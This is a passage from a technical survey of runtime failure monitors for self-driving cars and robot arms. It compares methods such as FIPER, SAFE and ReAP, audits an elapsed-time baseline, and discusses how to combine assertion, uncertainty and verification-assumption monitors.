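The results on real vehicles are less encouraging than those in simulation. On the small rover described earlier, the ensemble missed most of the failures caused by image filters or physical disturbances. With filters, all the monitors did much worse if they had to raise the alarm even a second or two early. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results, because the ensemble's AUROC was also low for faulty networks.

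Manchingal and colleagues instead used uncertainty to control a racing car's speed. The software slows the car when the network that classifies the road ahead is uncertain. They showed that the speed responds to the uncertainty as intended, but this result doesn't establish how many failures the slowing prevents or how early.

If an alarm slows the car instead of triggering the emergency brake, a false alarm only reduces speed a little, so the threshold can be lower. Slowing down also gives any later fallback more time, because a car that covers 40 metres in three seconds at 30 mph takes six seconds at 15 mph.

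## Early warning in robot manipulation and the effect of elapsed time

A robot arm stacking three blocks usually has no definite moment of failure, unlike a car that leaves the road. The arm may miss a block, push it out of reach and keep grasping at nothing until time runs out. Most manipulation experiments therefore count a run as failed if the task is unfinished at a fixed time limit, and don't record when things went wrong. Researchers then check whether the monitor raised an alarm at any point in the failed runs and none in the successful ones. This test is easier to pass than it looks because successful runs tend to stop early, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

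### FIPER: a novelty score and an entropy score

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for policies that generate movements from random noise. Such a policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. FIPER computes one score from the policy's input and another from its plans.

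The input score measures novelty by random network distillation. FIPER computes this score from the policy's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image, so the score should react mainly to changes that matter to the policy. The predictor network learns only from successful runs. FIPER adds up the scores from several recent decisions, because a policy can often cope with one strange image but not with a long series of them.

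The second score measures how undecided the policy is. FIPER draws many plans for the same scene, sorts the planned gripper positions into bins and computes their entropy, separately for each future step. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose the policy draws eight plans, and the bins run from 1 to 8:

| Planned positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 12.25 | 1 bit |
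| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5.25 | 3 bits |

In the first row, the robot can take either of two objects and has a clear plan for each. In the second row, it has no clear plan. Only the entropy is higher in the second row.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, because the policy may be able to handle an unfamiliar scene, and varied plans may only reflect varied demonstrations. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, with tolerances of 1 to 10%.

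They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block onto a target) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, they changed things like the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. They also introduced a measure that penalises late alarms, which later work calls time-weighted accuracy:

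time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average credit for failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm)

In time-weighted accuracy, the credit for a failed run is 1 minus the fraction of the time limit that had passed when the alarm was raised, or zero if there was no alarm. A monitor that flags every failure halfway to the limit, with no false alarms, has a balanced accuracy of 1 but a time-weighted accuracy of 0.75. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5 on both measures.

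| Task | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time (fraction of limit) | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Stacking | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| PushT | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| PushChair | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The best of four earlier methods averaged 0.69 balanced accuracy and 0.60 time-weighted accuracy. FIPER's entropy score alone reached 0.74 and 0.63, and adding the novelty score improved these results only a little.

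FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs, far above the tolerances. Some of those runs took place in changed conditions. The best-performing threshold was also set separately for each moment, and the guarantee on false alarms does not cover such thresholds. A constant threshold, which the guarantee does cover, reduced false alarms to 13% of successful runs but caught only 59% of failures. Raising an alarm on one high score instead of requiring two caught every failure but produced false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

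### SAFE: learning from labelled failures

Unlike FIPER, SAFE, another 2025 monitor, needs examples of failure. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. SAFE reads the internal activations of a VLA at each step, just before the layer that produces the movement, and a small network turns them into a risk score. The network learns from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, and conformal prediction on successful runs sets a threshold that changes over time. The labels let SAFE learn which activations go with failure, whereas FIPER can only measure what is unusual. SAFE also runs faster because it doesn't have to draw extra plans.

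SAFE's labels are crude, however, because every step of a failed run is labeled "failure", including the first steps, when the robot was still working normally. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead labeled when the failure began. They went frame by frame through 500 simulated runs for each of three VLAs and marked the point where the robot first clearly departed from the task, as well as any recovery.

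Such labels take a lot of work, so FailureSpot uses only a few of them for training. It first trains a detector on automatic labels, which mark a step as suspect if consecutive plans disagree or the planned movements are large. It then picks the runs this detector is least certain about, and people label those. The labeling budget was 15% of the runs from the three training tasks.

The table compares the AUROC of the simplest version of each detector on seven tasks that neither had trained on.

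| VLA | Single steps: SAFE | Single steps: FailureSpot | Whole runs: SAFE | Whole runs: FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| π0-FAST | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

With OpenVLA, neither detector distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better than chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that FailureSpot did slightly worse there because OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, which leaves no overlap between consecutive plans for the automatic labels to use.

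For π0, a detector trained only on the automatic labels did worse than chance. Its AUROC for single steps, averaged over familiar and new tasks, was 0.34, so it tended to rank normal steps as riskier than failing ones. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and its consecutive plans then agree closely. Adding the few human labels raised the AUROC to 0.93. As with the movement limits in SafeContract, a plausible written rule about movements worked for one network but not for another.

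### Changed conditions

SAFECAST keeps SAFE's detector but trains it on different runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, let the robot try again, and used these runs to train the detector and set its threshold. They then tested it under other changes, such as new objects, different lighting and clutter. The table gives F1 scores averaged over tolerances from 10 to 90%.

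| Robot and VLA | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The added runs helped in every case. But for the real robot with π0, both detectors had lower F1 scores than a rule that calls every run a failure, at every tolerance tested. That rule is useless as an alarm, but it scores well because about 58% of the runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged.

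The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues also added changes such as new lighting and table textures to the training runs than when they added only distracting objects and rewordings. None of these figures measures how early the alarms came.

### Predicting from the planned movement

A robot about to knock over a cup may still be in a scene that looks normal. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, therefore score the planned movement as well as the current image. Their monitor, ReAP, has two parts:

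1. A detector learns from labelled runs to compress the camera image into a short code and to turn that code into a risk score.
2. A predictor takes the current code and the planned movement and forecasts the code after the movement, usually ten steps later. The detector's scoring layer then rates the forecast.

An alarm from either part is enough. Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor used the plan by giving it plans from other runs of the same task, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

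They also ran FIPER and SAFE on the same simulated runs. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then time-weighted accuracy.

| VLA or policy | FIPER | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.808, 0.559 | 0.687, 0.622 | 0.770, 0.701 |
| π0 | 0.866, 0.683 | 0.869, 0.758 | 0.865, 0.780 |
| π0.5 | 0.815, 0.645 | 0.668, 0.589 | 0.785, 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.597, 0.541 | 0.559, 0.551 | 0.779, 0.651 |

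ReAP has the best time-weighted accuracy in all four cases, but FIPER matches or beats its balanced accuracy in three of them. In those three, ReAP's advantage comes from raising alarms earlier.

Part of that advantage comes from the training labels. ReAP's target stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE on the same rising target for the comparison. With its usual labels, SAFE had a higher balanced accuracy on OpenVLA (0.797 instead of 0.687), but its time-weighted accuracy was only 0.498, no better than never raising an alarm. On average, its alarms came 92.5% of the way through the run, counting a missed failure as 100%.

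Liu and colleagues also measured alarms against the start of the failure, which a language model estimated from frames of each run. With OpenVLA, ReAP detected 61 of 75 failures, and its alarms came on average about 43 steps before the failure began, or 8% of a 535-step run. SAFE detected 37, with alarms on average 5% of the run after the failure began. FIPER detected 51, with alarms on average 49% after. The test put FIPER at a disadvantage because it needs varied plans, and OpenVLA normally produces a single movement with no randomness, so the researchers had to generate the variation artificially. With π0, ReAP's alarms came 4.5% of the run before the failure began, and FIPER's came 18% after.

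An average lead like this can come from alarms unrelated to the failure. In the π0 test, an uncertainty score called Diff-DAgger had the longest average lead, 12% of the run. It flagged 59 of the 60 failed runs, but its balanced accuracy of 0.53 implies it also flagged about 93% of the successful ones. ReAP raised far fewer false alarms, so its lead is better evidence of early warning, but some of its early alarms may still have been coincidental.

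### How well a clock can do

The rising target rewards a detector for responding to anything that indicates how long the robot has been working. Elapsed time alone can separate failures from successes very well. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the published accuracy elapsed time could account for.

A monitor with only a clock, and no camera or access to the policy, can raise an alarm in any run still going after τ steps. If successful runs stop as soon as the task is done and failed runs continue to the time limit, this monitor will flag mostly failures.

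Let S(τ) be the share of successful runs that are over after τ steps, and F(τ) the same share for failed runs. The clock flags exactly the runs that last longer than τ. It therefore catches a share 1 − F(τ) of the failures and leaves a share S(τ) of the successes unflagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + S(τ) − F(τ))

A clock performs best at the τ that maximizes the gap S(τ) − F(τ). If that maximum is D, no monitor that relies only on the step count can exceed ½ × (1 + D).

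Suppose each run is limited to 40 steps, numbered from 0 to 39. Suppose also that five successful runs last 10, 12, 15, 18 and 30 steps, and five failed runs last 25, 40, 40, 40 and 40.

| Alarm at step | Successes already over | Failures still running | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
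| 30 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 39 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The largest gap is 0.8, so the ceiling is 0.90. The clock reaches this ceiling even when its alarm comes at the last step, too late to do anything about the failure. In that case, time-weighted accuracy drops to 0.50.

Anyone can compute the ceiling from the lengths of the runs before running any detector. Li and colleagues computed it for 25 published sets of runs and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful runs also continued to the limit.

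### The clock against FIPER

Because a ceiling uses the best τ in hindsight, Li and colleagues also tested the clock with FIPER's own procedure to make the comparison fair. They used the number of steps so far as the clock's score and set its threshold from the same successful runs. They also reran FIPER on the published runs and came within 0.05 of the original results on all five tasks.

| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Clock | Clock's ceiling | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Clock |
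|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.99 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.90 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock's balanced accuracy matched or beat FIPER's on four of the five tasks. It never raised an alarm on the stacking task because the successful calibration runs set its threshold too high.

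The clock is an assertion that the task must finish within a set number of steps. On four of the five tasks, this very simple assertion did at least as well as a combination of novelty and uncertainty when late warnings were not penalized.

On time-weighted accuracy, which takes lateness into account, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER, and it was clearly worse on stacking and the pretzel task. However, a clock with the best τ chosen in hindsight would have scored 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, both above FIPER's scores.

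All 198 failed runs on PushT lasted the full 38 steps, and nearly all successful ones ended sooner. FIPER caught 98% of the failures and the clock caught all of them. The difference was in false alarms, which FIPER raised in 56% of successful runs and the clock in 6%. In failed runs, FIPER's alarms came about a third of the way to the limit, while the clock's came on average almost nine tenths of the way, so the large gap on PushT does not mean that FIPER was responding to elapsed time.

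Li and colleagues also measured the share of FIPER's correct alarms that came after 95% of the successful calibration runs would have ended. It was 3% on stacking, 21% on PushT, 22% on sorting, 34% on the pretzel task and 70% on PushChair. FIPER's best result was on PushChair, but it is the weakest evidence for early warning because most of the correct alarms came late, the clock did just as well by both measures, and there were only ten failed runs.

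### Comparing runs at the same moment

One way to remove the clock's advantage is to compare only runs still in progress at a given time and check whether the monitor has raised an alarm by then. The clock classifies all of these runs the same way, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

At a quarter of the time limit, FIPER scored 0.547 on sorting, 0.601 on stacking, 0.533 on PushT and 0.669 on the pretzel task. PushChair had too few successful runs left to compare. FIPER was better than chance on sorting and stacking, but it was not reliably better than chance on PushT at any of the three moments tested. Its novelty score alone did at least as well as the full monitor on sorting (0.575) and stacking (0.650).

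The choice of test can also change which method looks best. Li and colleagues ranked the clock and five detectors on the sorting task, first over whole runs and then at a quarter of the limit. Fourteen of the 15 pairs switched order between the two rankings, but there were too few data to show that the order of the five detectors among themselves had really changed.

SAFE had already dealt with the problem differently, by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before scoring them. Li and colleagues show the effect of this shortening on a simple score from π0-FAST, the improbability of the network's least likely output. Its AUROC was 0.88 over whole runs and 0.63 over shortened ones. They did not rerun SAFE's trained detector.

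Even with shortened runs, a detector could score well by recognising the task rather than the failure, because some tasks fail more often than others. In a set of 500 runs over ten tasks, a baseline that used only each task's failure rate in other runs reached an AUROC of 0.84. Reporting results separately for each task avoids this problem.

### Changing only the stopping rule

The comparison with FIPER used runs that other researchers had recorded. Li and colleagues also ran their own experiment, fixing the analysis before they collected the data. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, controlled a simulated arm in 816 new runs across four tasks. Li and colleagues scored each run twice, once with the run continuing to the time limit even if the robot had already finished the task, and once with the record cut off at the first success.

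The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 under the first rule and 0.965 under the second (95% interval 0.946 to 0.981), although the robot behaved identically in both cases. As Li and colleagues point out, the result is nearly a mathematical certainty, because failed runs always reach the limit and the threshold comes from the lengths of successful runs. The experiment adds the finding that successful runs with a current VLA end well before the limit.

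A camera-based novelty score provided information that elapsed time did not. Among runs still going at a quarter, half and three quarters of the time limit, it predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68. But the score may add nothing to what the robot's joint positions and commands already show. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one detector on elapsed time, joint positions and commands, and a second on the same data plus the novelty score.

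Their first comparison, with 416 new runs, was inconclusive because one task had only four successes left at the moment of comparison. The second used 1,248 runs on two tasks. The images raised the AUROC by 0.0035, with an interval of 0.0007 to 0.0062. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice. This result applies only to one simple image score on two tasks. Vision may still matter, because the VLA used the camera to choose its commands, and both detectors had those commands among their inputs.

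### What the audit changes

When successful runs stop early, a monitor can achieve high balanced accuracy or AUROC over whole runs without giving early warning. This problem also affects any score that accumulates over time, such as STAC, which sums the disagreement between consecutive plans. On eleven published sets of runs, a clock that used only elapsed time scored between 0.89 and 1.00, and no version of STAC was significantly better. Römer and colleagues had also found that summed scores identify failures mostly by the length of the run, so FIPER sums only the most recent scores.

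The driving results are much less vulnerable to this problem because those studies mostly checked for alarms in short windows at fixed distances before a failure, and the car did not stop when it drove well.

FIPER still outperforms the calibrated clock on the stacking and pretzel tasks, though the pretzel task had only 20 test runs. Choosing FIPER's settings on one half of the test runs and scoring it on the other half lowered its time-weighted accuracy by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 on the pretzel task. Much of its advantage on the pretzel task may therefore come from choosing settings on the test data.

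ReAP's results need the same check. Its time-weighted accuracies lie between 0.65 and 0.78. A clock that raised its alarm halfway to the time limit would score 0.75 if every successful run had finished by then and every failed run was still going. A clock's actual score on ReAP's test runs would depend on their lengths, and Liu and colleagues did not include a clock in their comparison. Their measurements of timing relative to the start of the failure are stronger evidence, because a clock set to go off after successful runs end would usually be late by that standard.

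Elapsed time is still legitimate evidence of failure, because a robot that has taken longer than it ever needed before has probably failed. Any system can easily use a time limit as an alarm, so a more elaborate monitor is worth adding only if it warns earlier than the time limit would or catches failures the time limit would miss.

### What a claim of early warning needs

According to Li and colleagues, researchers who claim that a monitor gives early warning should state when runs stop. They should report both the highest score that elapsed time alone can reach and the score it gets when calibrated like the monitor. They should also compare runs at the same moment, task by task, and choose all settings without looking at the test runs.

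These checks show whether a monitor provides information beyond elapsed time. Showing that it warns early also requires someone to mark when each failure began, preferably without knowing when the alarm came. The lead time should then count from when the alarm is available, since computing it takes time. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, FIPER took 225 milliseconds per decision and ReAP's predictor took 81, both including the 67 that the policy itself needed. As in driving, the false-alarm rate must be reported with the lead time.

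Showing that the monitor relies on the camera images requires a further experiment, in which researchers alter or withhold the images but keep the robot's movements the same. In a small test on 20 recorded runs of the chair task, Li and colleagues covered a quarter of each image with a black rectangle. The novelty score rose sharply, but its AUROC for failure fell from 0.94 to 0.33. The score had reacted to the rectangle, which had nothing to do with whether the robot would succeed.

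A warning that comes before a failure may still come too late to prevent it. ReAP's alarms on the real robot were only recorded and did not change the robot's actions. Testing whether they would have helped requires a controlled trial in which the robot responds to alarms in some runs but not in others, and the researchers count both the failures it avoids and the otherwise successful runs it interrupts.

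## What each kind of monitor misses, and what combining them gains

Assertions and uncertainty estimates both miss some failures and raise some false alarms, but for different reasons.

| Monitor | No alarm, but the system fails | Alarm, but the system is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Nobody wrote a condition for this kind of error. | The system breaks a condition, but no harm follows. |
| Uncertainty estimate or novelty score | The network makes a confident error. | The input is unfamiliar, but the system handles it well. |

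All four can happen to the lane-keeping car. If the only rule is that the car must stay in its lane, it could hit a fallen tree without breaking the rule, or break the rule harmlessly to get round a parked van. Every network in an ensemble might mistake a seam of tar for the edge of the road. The first snow of winter might push a novelty score over its threshold even though the car still drives safely.

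These weaknesses look complementary. An assertion might catch an error that the model makes with high confidence, and an uncertainty estimate might catch an error that nobody thought to write an assertion for. The gain from adding a second monitor depends on how many of the first monitor's missed failures it catches.

### Confident errors

Kang and colleagues looked for confident errors in the output of their detector on street-camera video, which gives every box a confidence score. For each of their three assertions on this video, they took the ten highest-confidence errors it had caught and ranked their scores among those of all the detector's boxes. The highest-ranked errors were at about the 94th percentile, so a monitor that flags every box below some confidence level would have to flag about 94% of boxes to include such an error.

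Kang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based monitoring would not catch these errors. Their test supports this only for the detector's own confidence score, the one uncertainty measure they used. Such a score is unreliable on unfamiliar images, and this detector had not been trained on video.

An ensemble might have done better. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes a suitable way to combine several detectors. The method groups the boxes that mark the same object and averages their confidence over all the detectors, counting zero for each detector that drew no box. If one of five detectors draws a false box with 95% confidence and the other four draw nothing, the average is 19%. Averaging only over the detectors that drew the box would leave it at 95%.

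This works only if the other detectors don't make the same mistake, which they may if they were all trained on the same photographs. Kang and colleagues did not test an ensemble, so it is unclear how many of the confident errors in their study an ensemble would have caught.

The flicker assertion catches cars that the detector missed, and a missing box has no confidence score, so Kang and colleagues used the average score of the surrounding boxes instead. For these errors, the percentile reflects the detector's confidence in nearby boxes, not its confidence that the road was empty. *TRIM* (2026), on lidar detectors, notes more generally that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, so a monitor that relies on confidence has nothing to check. An ensemble avoids this problem when at least one member detects the car.

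If every detector misses the object, only information from another source can reveal the miss. The flicker check uses the neighbouring frames. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to detect missed people when the detector's internal values look normal.

The test also doesn't show how common confident errors are, because Kang and colleagues selected the ten most confident errors for each assertion. If the detector was unsure about most of the other errors, its confidence score could also have caught many of them.

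### A written rule about confidence

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a written rule on failures that a network does not flag. Their framework, FAME, turns requirements in signal temporal logic into small monitoring programs. In the test, the widely used detector YOLOv4 looked for pedestrians in camera images from a car in the CARLA simulator. The rule applied to any object within 30 metres ahead that the network classified as a pedestrian. While the object stayed in that range, the network had to detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

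If the monitor counts over the last 20 frames, it raises an alarm once the pedestrian has had a low score or no box in three of them. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time and under a megabyte of memory.

Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 hard ones, with rain, fog, low sun, and street furniture that partly hid the pedestrians. The detector failed to meet the requirement in 31 of the hard runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of them.

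In one of these runs, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned toward a low sun, and the glare made the detector miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor tracks objects over time, so it detected that the pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the zone.

Yang and Wang define a silent failure as a confident but wrong output. In the mailbox case the network's confidence dropped, so the failure wasn't silent by this definition, and a plain threshold at 0.8 would have caught it too. FAME's rule is pass-or-fail, but it relies partly on the network's own uncertainty, so catches like this one don't show that written conditions find failures that uncertainty estimates miss. The glare case is better evidence, since a pedestrian without a box has no confidence score.

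In the two runs that the monitor missed, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects that the network classifies as pedestrians, so it did not apply here. Yang and Wang describe this as a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue.

A car on the road can't check that rule, because the check requires knowing which objects really are pedestrians, which is what the detector is meant to determine. The simulator has this information, so engineers could use the rule to find such errors before release and retrain the network on them. To raise an alarm in traffic, they would need a condition on things the car can measure. They could require that an object classified as a statue never move, which would catch the error if the pedestrian was walking but not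 if they were waiting at the kerb. They could also require that an object's class never change, which would catch the error only if the network had classified the pedestrian correctly at some point.

Each such rule covers one more kind of error, and someone has to think of it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies several kinds of monitor to runway detection for landing aircraft, notes that consistency checks tend to be specific to one application and to require expertise in it. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, recommend starting more systematically, as safety engineering does. Engineers first list the types of fault that matter, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car or getting an object's direction wrong by less than 5 degrees, and then look for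 a way to detect each one. Such a list would probably have included the two errors that FAME missed, but it would not have provided a way to detect them.

The figure of 29 out of 31 is also uncertain, because with so few failures the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 99%. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the same requirement that the monitor checks. The result therefore measures how well a monitor can check that requirement without access to the ground truth about the scene, not how well it predicts collisions.

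The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm rate for the hard scenarios, where false alarms are more likely.

### Requiring either alarm or both

The simplest ways to combine two monitors are to act when either raises an alarm or only when both do. Suppose one monitor misses 40% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of harmless stretches of driving, while the other misses 30% and raises false alarms in 4%. The combined error rates depend on how often both monitors are wrong on the same cases.

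| Mistakes of the two monitors | Either: failures missed | Either: false alarms | Both: failures missed | Both: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0% | 9% | 70% | 0% |
| Are independent | 12% | 8.8% | 58% | 0.2% |
| Coincide as far as possible | 30% | 5% | 40% | 4% |

An either-rule misses a failure only when both monitors miss it. If their misses are independent, the combination misses 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of failures. If the weaker monitor misses every failure that the better one misses, the combination still misses 30%, and the weaker monitor can only add false alarms. Misses and false alarms can overlap to different degrees, so a real pair of monitors might have the miss rate from one row and the false-alarm rate from another.

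The robot monitor FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals indicate failure. Changing it to raise an alarm when either signal does caught the few failures it had missed, but produced false alarms in nearly all successful runs.

The separate detection rates of two monitors are a poor guide to how many failures they would catch together. On one of the circuits that Ayerdi and colleagues used for their rover, the mirroring check caught 35% of the failures caused by image filters, and an ensemble caught 31%. Raising an alarm whenever either monitor did could have caught anything from 35 to 66%, depending on how many failures both caught.

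A fair test would also hold the false-alarm rate constant. Any monitor catches more failures with a looser threshold, so raising an alarm when either monitor does is useful only if it catches more failures than the better monitor alone at the same false-alarm rate. Engineers can keep the combined rate within 5%, however the false alarms overlap, by setting each monitor's threshold for a 2.5% rate. Each monitor will then miss more failures than it would at 5%.

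### Why misses overlap

Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that redundancy reduces failure rates only if the redundant parts fail independently. Two monitors may fail together because they can share a sensor or training data, or because one cause can defeat both. In fog, for example, a camera network may find no vehicles, leaving no boxes for an assertion to check or a confidence score to rate.

Engineers can measure overlap by running both monitors on the same failures. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines a similar measure for groups of detectors, based on the share of results that at least one detector gets wrong. If two detectors each get 10% of objects wrong, this share is 10% if they always err together, 19% if their errors are independent and 20% if their errors never coincide. Engineers can apply the same count to monitors by counting missed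 failures instead of wrong detections.

Sorting failures by cause shows where a second monitor helps. In the invented example below, an assertion and an ensemble each catch 50 of 100 failures.

| Cause | Failures | Caught by the assertion | Caught by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network loses track of an object | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| The network gives an object the wrong class | 50 | 5 | 40 |

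If the two monitors are independent within each cause, they jointly miss 4 of the first 50 failures and 9 of the other 50, or 13 in all. If they were independent across all the failures, they would jointly miss 25, given their totals. Monitors with different strengths can therefore do better together than overall independence would suggest. If both had been good at lost objects and poor at wrong classes, they would have done worse.

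In safety engineering, diagnostic coverage is the share of faults that a mechanism detects. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it the most promising way to judge uncertainty estimates. Because a fault is either present or absent, a monitor only needs a score that passes a threshold when the fault occurs, not a realistic probability. Reporting coverage for each type of fault would let engineers compare assertions and uncertainty estimates on the same scale.

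Another suggestion is to use uncertainty to settle disagreements. When a lidar network and a camera network disagree about a vehicle, the system could rely on the one with the lower uncertainty. But it would then accept the wrong answer if the mistaken network were the more confident one.

### Does the safety proof still apply?

Rules that raise an alarm when either monitor fires, or only when both do, treat the monitors as detecting the same failure, but monitors can also check different things. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) starts from a mathematical proof, made before release, that a system with a neural controller will stay safe. The proof holds only under certain assumptions, and a separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it is currently true.

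One of their test systems is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. It counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The method has three steps:

1. Engineers prove that the vehicle is safe if two assumptions hold: its position and heading lie within a certain region, and it moves and takes measurements as their model predicts.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it. To check the position, for example, a program keeps many guesses about where the vehicle is, weights each by how well it fits the sonar readings and reports the total weight of the guesses inside the region.
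3. They combine the two probabilities into one for the whole proof.

The proof needs both assumptions, so it is natural to multiply their probabilities. If they are 90% and 80%, the result is 72%. An average would be misleading, because for 90% and 10% it would be 50%, while the product is 9%.

Multiplication is exact only if the assumptions are independent. An earlier position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a blurry sonar image. The blur may make the vehicle miss an obstacle, misjudge its distance or report one that isn't there, so several assumptions can fail at once.

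When assumptions can fail from a shared cause, the effect of treating them as independent depends on whether the proof needs all of them or only one. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If the proof needs both, it applies 90% of the time, but multiplying gives 81%, which is too cautious. If it needs only one, as with two redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 99%, but the true figure is still 90%. This overestimate is dangerous, and the same mistake makes a rule that raises an alarm when either monitor does look better than it is.

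Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on the underwater vehicle and on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill within 110 steps. In some runs they broke the assumptions, for example by jamming one of the vehicle's fins or making the hill steeper. The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting whether the underwater vehicle would stay safe or the car would reach the top in time.

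| Method | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the system's state | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor of the model's accuracy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Combination learned from joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone. For the underwater vehicle, multiplying the two monitors' outputs added only about 0.02 to the better monitor's score. The large gain came from a method that had learned from recorded runs how the two outputs vary together. This method needs data from both monitors at the same moments, which developers who build their monitors separately may not have.

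In the experiments, when the assumptions did not hold, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. A low probability that the proof applies is therefore not the same as a high probability of failure. If the monitors are accurate, the combined figure is a lower limit on the probability of safety.

Leaving out assumptions that don't matter at the moment brings this limit closer to the true probability. For example, once the underwater vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that it has not overlooked one is irrelevant. A monitor that always required every assumption would raise more needless alarms.

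The method doesn't require anyone to list every way the system might fail, because the proof covers everything that can happen while its assumptions hold. But it does require a proof of something useful. In the position paper, the network that interprets the sonar images was too complex to include in the proof, so Ruchkin and colleagues assumed that its errors stay within a certain bound. A proof for the lane-keeping car would probably need a similar assumption about its camera network. Checking that assumption on the road brings back the original monitoring problem, and confident errors would be as hard to detect as before.

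### The cost of acting on an alarm

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) measured both how well uncertainty identifies bad driving plans and what happens when a cautious fallback replaces them. Their planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible paths for the next four seconds and picks the best. To measure its uncertainty, they sample 100 of these paths, group them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and add up the scores in each group. They then scale the five totals to sum to 1 and compute the entropy, which is high if several directions score about equally well. The alarm threshold is half the maximum entropy.

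The test of this measure, called cluster entropy, used 12,146 moments from recorded drives and counted a plan as failed if its driving score was zero. Cluster entropy flagged 62.8% of the failed plans. Two other entropy measures flagged almost as many (62.5% and 61.7%), while a third alternative flagged only 41.3%. Cluster entropy's overall accuracy was 73.6%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have reached 84.4%, because only 15.6% of plans failed.

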